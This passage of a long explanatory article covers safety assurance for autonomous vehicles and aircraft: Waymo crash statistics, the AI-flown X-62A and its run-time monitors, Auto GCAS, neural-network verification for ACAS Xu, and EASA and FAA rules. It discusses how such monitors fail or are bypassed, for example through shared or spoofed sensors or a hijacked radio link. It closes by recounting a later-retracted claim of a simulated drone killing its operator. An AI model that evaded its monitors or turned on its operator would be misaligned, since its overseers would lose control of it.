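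The human benchmark is more open to argument. Many minor crashes are never reported to the police, so researchers have to estimate their number, and a high estimate makes human drivers look worse. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. But the differences are too large for these objections to eliminate. Even if the true human rate were only half the benchmark, a 96 percent reduction would still be a 92 percent reduction.

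Koopman, the safety engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, makes a different criticism. He argues that robotaxis have not driven far enough to show that they cause fewer deaths, and that a good average does not excuse behaviour that would be negligent in a human driver. A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 illustrates the second point. A Waymo struck a nine-year-old who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school during the morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. The NTSB places the crash in a 25-mile-an-hour zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour zone. It appears in the statistics as one injury crash, and many human drivers might also have had it. NHTSA is investigating, in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), whether the car should have been driving more cautiously with so many children nearby.

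### How many miles without a death would be enough

Road deaths are rare even with human drivers, so it takes a long time to show that an autonomous car causes fewer. The zero-event rule, which required 3 billion failure-free hours from an aircraft system, also applies to miles driven without a death. If a fleet drives 3/*r* miles without a death, that shows with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below *r* deaths per mile, because at a rate of *r* the chance of driving that far without a death is e^(−3), or about 5 percent.

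In 2023, 1.26 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 238 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation in 2016 with an earlier rate of 1.09 and got 275 million.

In October 2025, NHTSA noted that Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July and was adding about two million a week. At that rate it would have reached 238 million in early November 2026, but because its fleet was growing, it probably got there sooner.

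The calculation applies only if nobody has died, but Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. Hardly anyone would blame the Waymo, but the figures for human drivers also include fatal crashes that those drivers didn't cause. If one death counts, the required distance rises from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*, or 376 million miles. Analysts should decide which deaths count before they look at the results, because otherwise they can find reasons to exclude deaths that don't suit their conclusion.

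### New roads and new software releases

Waymo's strong crash record comes mainly from city streets. The data in the peer-reviewed study end seven months before the software release that made the cars drive past stopped school buses, and ten months before the company began carrying paying passengers on freeways.

A fleet can have an excellent average safety record and still be dangerous on one type of road. In a hypothetical example, human drivers have 2 serious crashes per 10 million miles on both city streets and freeways. A robotaxi fleet drives 190 million miles on city streets, with 0.2 serious crashes per 10 million miles, and 10 million miles on freeways, with 4 per 10 million miles. It has about 4 serious crashes on each type of road, or 8 in total, compared with 40 for human drivers over the same distance. The company can truthfully report 80 percent fewer serious crashes than human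 drivers, even though its cars have twice the human rate on freeways.

Waymo would have to count freeway miles separately to show by the zero-event rule that its cars cause fewer deaths on freeways than human drivers do. Freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so the test requires more miles. If the human rate on freeways were half the national rate, Waymo would need about 476 million freeway miles without a death. Even that would not show how safe the cars are for road workers, because very few of those miles pass a construction zone.

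Software releases are a problem for the same reason. At two million miles a week, a release would take about 119 weeks to accumulate 238 million miles, but the release that introduced the school-bus behaviour and the one that corrected it were 11 weeks apart. Most of the software stays the same from one release to the next, so miles driven on earlier releases are still some evidence about the current one. How much weight to give them is a matter of judgement, and the August 2025 release showed that a change to one component can bring out dangerous behaviour in another.

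A company therefore has to watch for signs that appear sooner than deaths or serious injuries, such as broken traffic rules, near misses and failures in simulated repeats of earlier incidents. Cars running the August 2025 release drove roughly 17 million miles between mid-September and the end of the update, and their behaviour at school buses caused no collisions, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem. Waymo's monitoring detected a car passing a bus about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet, and its engineers found the cause before the end of October.

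## An AI-flown fighter jet and the monitors that can take over from it

Waymo changed its software faster than its cars could build up a driving record on any one release. The US Air Force faced the same problem more severely with the X-62A, a modified F-16 flown in mock dogfights in 2023 by software trained with machine learning. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The software changed too quickly for a flight record to show it was safe, so the Air Force relied on simpler systems and pilots in the cockpit to take control if it went wrong.

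### How the software learned to fly, and the limits around it

The X-62A is a two-seater whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft, which makes it suitable for testing experimental controls. The Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, ran the dogfighting programme with the school.

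The programme's software first flew simulated F-16s. Less than three years later, in early December 2022, developers loaded it into the real aircraft, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Researchers often train such software by reinforcement learning. The program tries an action, receives a reward or a penalty, and learns over thousands to millions of simulated attempts which actions bring the most reward. If the simulated jet turns slightly tighter than the real one, the program may learn a manoeuvre the real jet cannot complete. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly the software after training to check how live flight differs from the simulator.

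*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes the limits that the X-62A places on any experiment. The aircraft confines experimental software to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle, so a pilot has room to recover. Automatic "safety trips" monitor measurements such as the angle of attack, the roll rate and the load on the airframe. If any measurement passes its limit, the experimental software switches off and a safety pilot can fly the aircraft as an ordinary F-16.

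The safety pilots on board could also disengage the software themselves. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds, less time than most people need to notice and correct a mistake. At that range, safety must have depended mainly on how the team had planned the encounter.

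The pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the software changed between flights, and even 21 flights without a takeover would show with 95 percent confidence only that pilots need to take over on fewer than about one flight in seven. The Air Force did not disclose who won, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*.

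### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2026

The Air Force is testing drones to fly alongside crewed fighters, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft. The YFQ-42A, built by General Atomics, first flew in August 2025. In February 2026 it flew for more than four hours while a person on the ground sent it mission-level commands and its software determined how to carry them out, as Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*.

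On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics reviewed the crash with the Air Force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. The company corrected the software, and flights resumed on 20 May.

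An autopilot needs to know the weight and centre of gravity because they determine how the aircraft responds to its controls. If the centre of gravity is further back than the autopilot assumes, a given movement of the tail swings the nose further than intended. Just after takeoff, the aircraft has little height in which to correct this.

The company's president said the fault came from a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Mission software decides where the aircraft should go, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces to take it there. The crash is therefore poor evidence about whether AI can be trusted with a mission. But it shows that a monitor over the mission software might not be enough, because any rescue command it gave would probably have gone through the same faulty autopilot.

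Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", meaning that the Air Force would rather lose aircraft in testing than discover their faults in operation. That is reasonable over an empty desert, but less so when a drone flies next to a crewed aircraft. By September 2026 the FQ-42A was flying alongside crewed fighters, as Trevithick (2026) reports in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*.

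The programme has since moved quickly. *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a competing design had flown by early October and that the Air Force wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that a YFQ-42A fired a missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

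### Run-time assurance

The X-62A's safety trips are an example of run-time assurance, a design in which a simpler, trusted monitor watches a complex controller and takes over before the vehicle breaks a safety limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the general scheme:

1. The primary controller proposes a command. It can be learned software, a conventional autopilot or a human pilot.
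2. The monitor works out whether the vehicle could still reach safety after following that command.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it could not, a backup controller replaces or adjusts the command, for example by braking or climbing.
5. A separate rule decides when the primary controller gets control back.

The second step is harder than checking whether the vehicle has broken a limit, because the monitor has to act while the backup can still work. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash.

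For example, a drone might be flying towards a geofence at 20 metres a second. It can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and its systems take half a second to react. It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before it starts to slow down and 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking, so it needs 60 metres to stop. If its position may be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor must act 65 metres before the boundary. In general, for a speed *v*, reaction time *t*, braking rate *a* and position error *e*, the distance is:

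*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

At 10 metres a second, the same drone needs only 22.5 metres to stop. A monitor with a fixed line at 65 metres would stop a slow drone far too early, so the switching rule must account for speed.

The result is accurate only if the numbers in the formula are. If a tailwind or a weak motor reduces the braking rate to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 77 metres to stop and overshoots the boundary by about 12 metres, even if its measured position is exactly right. Designers therefore have to use the lowest braking rate they expect, which means the monitor will usually act sooner than necessary.

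Many aircraft cannot stop in the air, so they need a different kind of refuge. A fixed-wing drone might fly to a clear area and circle there. Engineers can sometimes calculate every safe combination of position and speed in advance. When there are too many combinations, the monitor can simulate the escape manoeuvre on board several times a second and check whether it would work. Errors accumulate over a longer simulation, which is a reason to keep the refuge close.

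Some monitors switch abruptly to the backup, while others make the smallest change that keeps the vehicle safe. If the drone is 70 metres from the boundary and its primary controller commands 25 metres a second, the second kind of monitor would allow just under 21, the fastest speed from which the drone could still stop in time. The permitted speed would then fall as the drone got closer. This avoids sudden braking, but it takes more computing and a more complicated program, which engineers must verify.

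Run-time assurance is attractive because engineers do not have to verify the monitor again whenever they change the primary controller. An Air Force Research Laboratory official credited the X-62A's safety trips with letting the team update the aircraft's software and fly it again within hours. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues' *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (2020), funded by NASA and the FAA, examines whether the method could be an alternative to today's development assurance. Its test case is an imaginary electric aircraft that lands itself.

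Hobbs and her co-authors caution in their tutorial that the quality of the primary controller still matters when a monitor can take over. Suppose the monitor fails once in every 10,000 attempts to rescue the aircraft. If the aircraft needs rescuing from the primary controller's flying once in 1,000 hours, it gets into serious trouble once in 10 million hours, but if it needs rescuing every hour, that rises to once in 10,000 hours.

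### The system that takes control from fighter pilots

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 rolled into a dive and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him three times over the radio to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

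The Air Force had installed Auto GCAS in the autumn of 2014. Here the pilot is the primary controller. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It stops as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

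Its designers ranked their requirements in an order that may seem odd for a safety device:

- **Do no harm.** The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when equipment it depends on has failed.
- **Do not interfere.** It must not act during landings, and it must tell the pilot when a recovery begins and ends.
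- **Prevent collisions.** It must act when the predicted recovery path would meet the terrain, including a safety margin.

The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually or turn the system off. A setting for low-level flying reduces the safety margin and therefore the protection.

The ranking makes sense because pilots would not use a system that got in their way. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision coming, would probably make pilots switch it off. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to decide that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a pull-up that would avoid the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, and so should almost never notice the system.

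Auto GCAS had saved about a dozen pilots, according to official tallies from the early 2020s. Some of them might have recovered on their own, but probably only a few, because the system waits so long before taking over.

Both Auto GCAS and the original MCAS on the 737 MAX could move an aircraft's nose against the pilot's command. Auto GCAS serves the pilot's intent, because an unconscious pilot can't give a useful command but would certainly want the aircraft to recover. It also checks its supporting equipment, lets the pilot interrupt it and is part of pilot training. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack vane and kept restarting after pilots corrected it, and the pilots didn't know it existed.

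### A hazard analysis of a neural-network wingman

Engineers can use Leveson's method to look for unsafe control actions before they build a test aircraft. In their hazard analysis, Hobbs and colleagues apply it to a planned test in which a neural network would steer a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. A monitor would keep the two aircraft apart and hold the wingman inside a geofence. The safety trips on the X-62A, or on a similarly equipped Learjet, would be a second layer of protection, and a safety pilot would be a third.

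The analysis begins with five losses: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure of the mission. Six hazards could lead to them, and each hazard gives a constraint:

| Hazard | Possible losses | Constraint on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Too close to another aircraft or the ground | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage | Keep the minimum separation |
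| Loss of control | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage | Stay under control |
| Leaving the permitted airspace | The same three, plus the consequences of entering prohibited airspace | Stay inside it |
| Too violent a manoeuvre | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage | Stay within the limits of the pilot and the structure |
| Losing the recorded data | Mission failure | Store the data until someone has copied it |
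| Not carrying out the plan | Mission failure | Carry out the planned operations |

The constraints do little more than turn the hazards round. The analysis becomes useful when the engineers follow each signal between the network, the monitor, the pilots and the aircraft, and ask how it could become unsafe. Three of the results are:

- The neural network orders a turn towards the lead aircraft because its training ignored separation. The engineers must penalise such behaviour in training, or train the network with a monitor in place.
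- The monitor corrects a dangerous command too late because its calculation took too long. It must finish within a set part of each control cycle.
- The monitor sends a speed in feet per second to equipment that expects knots. An intended 500 feet per second would become 500 knots, or about 844 feet per second. Both sides must use the same units.

In the last two cases the monitor itself creates the danger, and a team that thought of it only as protection could easily miss this. The exercise also showed that the crew needed more information about what the network and the monitor were doing. It led the engineers to add a pre-test check that the wingman was far enough from the boundary and the lead aircraft for the monitor to work.

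The analysis doesn't estimate how often any of this would happen, and it presents its detailed requirements as work in progress. It assumes daylight, good weather, no nearby traffic and no enemy. Many of the requirements end with the safety pilot taking over, for example when the monitor sends no signal. A drone such as the YFQ-42A has nobody on board to take over, so its designers need another solution for each of those cases.

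### Where monitors fall short

A monitor can enforce only the limits it has been given. The wingman's monitor tracks the distance to the lead aircraft but not the turbulent air behind that aircraft, which could make the wingman lose control. The designers left that hazard to the safety pilot and planned to train the network to avoid it. A team can add limits as it discovers hazards, and a method like Leveson's helps it find them earlier. But a monitor that checked only speed and distance would not have stopped Cruise's robotaxi from pulling over with a woman underneath it.

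A monitor can also fail because it shares sensors with the primary controller. A false satellite position misleads both, so the monitor in the worked example would let the drone cross the boundary. The usual defence is to give the monitor a separate source of data and to reject implausible values. The safety pilot can also check the position by looking out of the window. Auto GCAS does not act when its supporting equipment has failed, since a faulty navigation unit might otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. This leaves the pilot without protection but adds no new danger. Checks on incoming data can also miss errors. On Qantas 72, false angle readings of about 50 degrees got past the computers because of the timing of the spikes.

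Sometimes no safe command exists, for example when a crew switches the monitor on with the aircraft already too close to a boundary. The hazard analysis therefore calls for a warning before the crew switches it on. In other cases, the solution is for the monitor to act early enough that an escape always remains. This works well for terrain, which doesn't move, but another aircraft may turn unexpectedly. In the wingman test, the lead pilot would fly a planned manoeuvre and deviate from it only within set bounds. An opponent in a real dogfight will manoeuvre unpredictably, so the monitor could guarantee separation only by keeping the drone so far away that it could hardly fight.

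Needless interventions are the hardest to eliminate because every extra metre of safety margin produces more of them. When a monitor pulls up an F-16 whose pilot is deliberately flying low, it acts against the operator's intent, even if its purpose is good. The right balance depends on how much harm an interruption does. Lift doors can reopen needlessly many times a day because passengers lose only a few seconds, but an unwanted climb could expose a fighter to enemy fire. Intervening at the last moment and changing the command as little as possible both reduce the conflict.

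An F-16 pilot can also interrupt Auto GCAS or turn it off. A drone's operator has to send that command over a radio link, which may fail or be hijacked. The drone's designers must therefore decide before the flight which limits a remote operator may override and which the monitor will always enforce.

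## Collision-avoidance neural networks and the rules for certifying learned software

A run-time monitor lets engineers fly a learned controller that they have not verified, as the Air Force did with the X-62A. To certify learned software for everyday use, a regulator will usually want evidence about the software itself. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University produced such evidence for a set of small neural networks that advise a drone how to avoid other aircraft. Of the 171 checks they ran on the advice, 130 ended in a proof, 36 found a counterexample, and five ran out of time. Regulators are still working out how much weight to give this kind of evidence.

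### Why DO-178C strains with a neural network

Under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for them. A reviewer can then trace any line of code to the requirement it serves. The team also measures which parts of the code its tests run. At assurance level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For a rule to turn when an intruder is close and approaching, the tests must show that changing only the distance can change the outcome, and that changing only the direction can too. If no test runs a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no requirement.

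Neither check reveals much about a neural network. A network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by numerical weights and adds up the results. In the most common design, it passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A few dozen lines of code can do this for a network of any size, and a single test may run every line. The weights determine how the network behaves, and a training program adjusts them until the outputs match a set of examples. No requirement specifies an individual weight, and a reviewer could not tell whether a weight of −0.37 should be −0.38.

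The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes a broken link between a learned function and its requirements. Designers normally derive detailed requirements from general ones and can explain each step. With a learned function, the trained algorithm replaces the detailed requirements, and nobody can trace its thousands of weights back to the general requirements. Engineers may also be unable to list the ways the function could go wrong, which is the starting point for a failure analysis. The work after training is still conventional, since engineers can use DO-178C to show that the aircraft's computer carries out the network's arithmetic correctly.

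### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, was designed around a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes that holds scores for the possible advice in a huge number of situations. Researchers built an experimental replacement for the table, made up of 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the networks and introduces a program to verify them.

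Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The choice of network depends on the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which can take nine values, and the previous advice, which can take five.

The network scores five possible advisories and recommends the one with the lowest score. The five are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

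Each network has six hidden layers with 300 nodes in total. If the layers are equal in size, the network has 13,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards but far too many to review by hand.

### How a solver proves a property

One property that the researchers checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. To make this precise, they gave limits for each input. With distance *ρ* in feet, direction *θ* and relative heading *ψ* in radians, speeds *v* in feet per second and scores *s*, the property is:

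For every input with 1,500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*(own) ≥ 980 and *v*(intruder) ≥ 960,

*s*(clear) > min{*s*(weak left), *s*(weak right), *s*(strong left), *s*(strong right)}

There are infinitely many such inputs, so no amount of testing can cover them. The solver looks for an exception instead:

1. It reverses the property and searches for an input within the limits for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, or ties for it.
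2. It writes the network as equations. The weighted sums are linear, and a standard method called simplex solves linear equations and inequalities efficiently. The difficulty is that each node has two cases, passing its sum on or passing on zero.
3. It works out the range of each node's sum. If the sum is always positive within the limits, only one case is possible and the node becomes linear.
4. It lets the remaining nodes break their rule temporarily and repairs them one at a time.
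5. If it has repaired a node five times without settling it, it splits the problem in two and tries each case.

If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values are a counterexample, and engineers can feed them to the network to see the bad advice. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

A toy network with one input *x* and the output max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*) shows both results. Suppose the claim is that the output never exceeds 0.5 when *x* is between 0 and 1. Within those limits the first node always outputs *x* and the second always outputs 0, so the network's output equals *x*, and *x* = 0.7 is a counterexample. If the claim is that the output never exceeds 1, the solver proves it by finding that an output above 1 contradicts the limits on *x*, without splitting either node into cases.

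Splitting each of 300 nodes into two cases would produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits, so it is essential to avoid splits. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this exponential growth had limited earlier solvers to networks about a tenth as large. Katz and colleagues often had to split only about 10 percent of the nodes before all the others were settled.

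### What the 2017 study proved and what it found violated

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear" score stays at or below 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | All proved |
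| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: never "clear" | 42 | All proved |
| Four properties requiring particular advice in particular situations, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | 1 each | All proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

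The 35 violations in the second row were harmless. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so when a drone is already turning, they may give "clear" a poor score even if the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable, which means the property had been too strict. The violation in the last row was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already suggested this problem, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

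The 42 proofs in the third row took about eight hours of computing in total, but one of the four single-network proofs took 50 hours.

They also tested whether a slight change in the inputs could change the advice. For three of the five sample inputs, the advice stayed the same for every size of change they tried. For the other two, a change of 0.05 was enough to alter it. The advice has to change somewhere between a situation that calls for a turn and one that doesn't, so this isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers could prove a similar guarantee for all inputs at once only on small networks.

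### What the proofs leave open

A proof about a neural network covers how it responds to the inputs it receives, but those inputs may be wrong. The researchers proved that one network advises "clear of conflict" for certain intruders at least 12,000 feet away. If a faulty sensor reports such an intruder at 12,000 feet when it is actually at 2,000, the network will still advise "clear of conflict". Similarly, the flight computers on Qantas 72 followed their algorithm using a false angle of attack.

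The property may also be weaker than it sounds. In the example with the intruder straight ahead, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at about 1,940 feet a second, so they would meet in under a second. Even if the drone began a strong turn instantly, it would move only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof shows that the network gives sensible advice in an emergency, but the aircraft might still collide. Somebody would have to prove similar properties at longer distances, where a turn can still help.

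Rounding is a smaller gap. The mathematics assumes exact numbers, but the solver used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds. Katz and colleagues regularly checked the accumulated error and corrected their equations if it exceeded one millionth. They suggested repeating the final calculations in exact arithmetic for a firmer guarantee. The drone's computer also rounds, perhaps differently, which could change the advice when two scores are almost equal.

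The largest gap is that each proof covers a single decision. An encounter may last a minute or more, in which the drone and the intruder both turn and each piece of advice helps determine which network gives the next one. The drone could turn left, then right, and end up back on a collision course even if every decision looked reasonable. Katz and colleagues did not verify that following the advice prevents collisions. They proposed combining their method with earlier work that identified situations in which a table-based version of the system keeps aircraft apart.

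### Larger networks and networks for images

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, but a camera image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Networks for images usually apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture, an operation called convolution. In November 2026, *Conv-Reluplex* proposed a verification framework for such networks that builds on the 2017 solver. The solver extends naturally to convolutions because they are also weighted sums, which it can treat as linear.

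Other solvers can handle larger networks, some with millions of weights, by calculating bounds for whole layers at once. Their proofs mostly concern small changes to one image. For example, they can prove that no slight change in brightness makes the network miss a particular pedestrian, which is much weaker than proving that it will recognise every pedestrian. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) puts the lack of a well-defined specification first among the problems of learned perception. Faster solvers won't fix this, because nobody can define a pedestrian as a set of pixel values the way an engineer can define "straight ahead and approaching" with five inequalities.

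### The European proposals

In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI by the role left to people. At Level 0, the AI processes information without influencing decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person who decides. At Level 2, it decides or acts automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention. ACAS Xu could be at Level 1 if a remote pilot chooses whether to follow its advice, Level 2 if the pilot watches while the drone follows it, or Level 3 if the pilot isn't involved.

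EASA's main proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, dates from 10 November 2025 and applies the European Union's AI Act to aviation. It is not binding, and consists of detailed specifications, acceptable ways of meeting them and guidance. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it is aimed at Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal planned for 2026 would adapt it to the separate fields of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them in September.

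Manufacturers don't have to wait for the final text, because EASA already applies its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one design. In June 2026, EASA published a draft of a third concept paper, which it says extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning.

EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants applicants to show that the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Uber would have struggled to show this for the employees in its test cars.

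### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's roadmap has no legal force. Under it, manufacturers work within the existing rules, which require a system to perform its intended function and keep the risk from its failures acceptably low. The agency and each applicant agree on the evidence needed for that project. The roadmap scheduled position papers for early 2026 on particular uses of AI but gave no date for general guidance.

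The FAA wants companies to begin with uses where a failure would matter least, and names experimental aircraft and small drones as good places to gain experience. It does not rank systems by how much they do without a person. It also tells developers not to describe AI in human terms. It holds that a learned function can do an autopilot's work but cannot be a copilot, because the designer is responsible for what the function does.

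The two agencies ask for much the same evidence, though EASA has been more specific:

| Evidence | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How the team selected, labelled and protected the data, and whether they represent real operations | No general list yet; designers must deal with bias that affects safety |
| Operating conditions | A declared domain, with validation in normal, abnormal and extreme cases | The full range of conditions expected during the product's life |
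| Generalisation, meaning performance on inputs not used in training | Proof of adequate performance and of robustness to disturbances | Tests and analysis agreed for each project, with extensive stress testing |
| Monitoring in service | Ways to detect declining performance, changing data, attacks and unexpected behaviour | The aircraft's existing safety programme, plus fresh assurance for every new version |

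For the ACAS Xu networks, the operating conditions would include the ranges of distance and speed. The training data come from the lookup table, so any mistakes in the table could pass to the networks. A pedestrian detector raises harder questions about data. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a detector trained in summer that then has to detect people in winter clothes.

The FAA treats software that keeps learning in flight as a separate problem. Software that stops learning before approval stays the same until the manufacturer updates it, so engineers can examine the version that will fly. If the software changes itself in service, they can't examine every version, and it might learn something wrong from one bad flight. The agency gives this problem a low priority, expects it to remain a research topic for more than three years, and suggests that it may need new rules, such as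 repeated certification.

### The joint industry standard

Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has been writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee's first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examines why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI. A draft of the new standard went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and the target for publication was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

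Such a standard is voluntary, and it helps a manufacturer get approval only if the regulator accepts it as a way of meeting the rules, as regulators have done with DO-178C. It covers how a team develops and assures a learned function, so any limit on automation would come from the regulator. EASA and the FAA both need such a standard to turn general questions about data, operating conditions and generalisation into tasks that a team can complete and an inspector can check.

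Reinforcement learning appears to fall largely outside the first edition of the standard. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate study, due in June 2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. The ACAS Xu networks, which learned from the table's outputs, would fit the standard better than software that learned to dogfight by trial and error.

### Whether learned software can reach the highest assurance level

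The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for functions that stop learning before approval. In 2024 it thought common methods for highly critical functions of this kind might be possible in three to five years. Supporters can also argue that the ACAS Xu proofs cover every input within their limits, which ordinary tests of conventional software don't. The lookup table has the right answer for each situation it contains, so engineers can use it as a detailed requirement and compare the networks with it, which could restore some of the lost traceability.

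One argument against certifying these networks is that the proofs cover little. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, but an inspector would also want to know what the networks do in situations those properties don't describe. The FAA requires that anything a system does beyond its intended function be harmless. It calls this requirement "innocuity" and considers it the hardest thing to show for AI. Ferreira and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can validate a learned perception function over all its operating conditions. They also argue that a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so its confidence scores don't reliably warn of errors.

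Testing can fill only part of the gap. Earlier versions of the collision-avoidance system went through 1.5 million simulated encounters. That many encounters without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the system fails in fewer than one in 500,000, by the same rule that gave 3 billion flight hours for an aircraft system. Computers might be able to simulate the 3 billion encounters needed to show a failure rate below one in a billion, but the result would apply only to real encounters that resemble the simulated ones.

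The optimists have the better case for small functions like ACAS Xu, which have few inputs and a trusted table to check the network against. The critics are right so far about networks that process camera images, because these have no equivalent reference. The FAA plans to study both kinds and may well find that they need different rules.

The highest assurance level may not always be necessary. The FAA suggests that level D could be enough for a small drone, even where a fault might cause loss of control. On a larger aircraft, the manufacturer could add a simple, fully verified monitor as a backup to the network. The FAA then asks why the backup doesn't fly the aircraft all the time if it can guarantee safety. One answer is that a safe backup can still be nearly useless. For example, it might keep a drone so far from other aircraft that the drone never reaches its destination.

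## Could a vehicle work against its operator on purpose?

In May 2023, a US Air Force colonel told a conference in London that a drone in a simulation had killed its operator so it could keep destroying targets. He later said he had misspoken and the Air Force had never run such an experiment. The accidents and incidents described so far resulted from false data, badly ranked goals, stored instructions or flawed software. None of the vehicles involved is known to have worked against its operators on purpose. Engineers can still work out what would lead a machine to do so, and American military guidance already tells designers to prevent it.

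### Colonel Hamilton's drone

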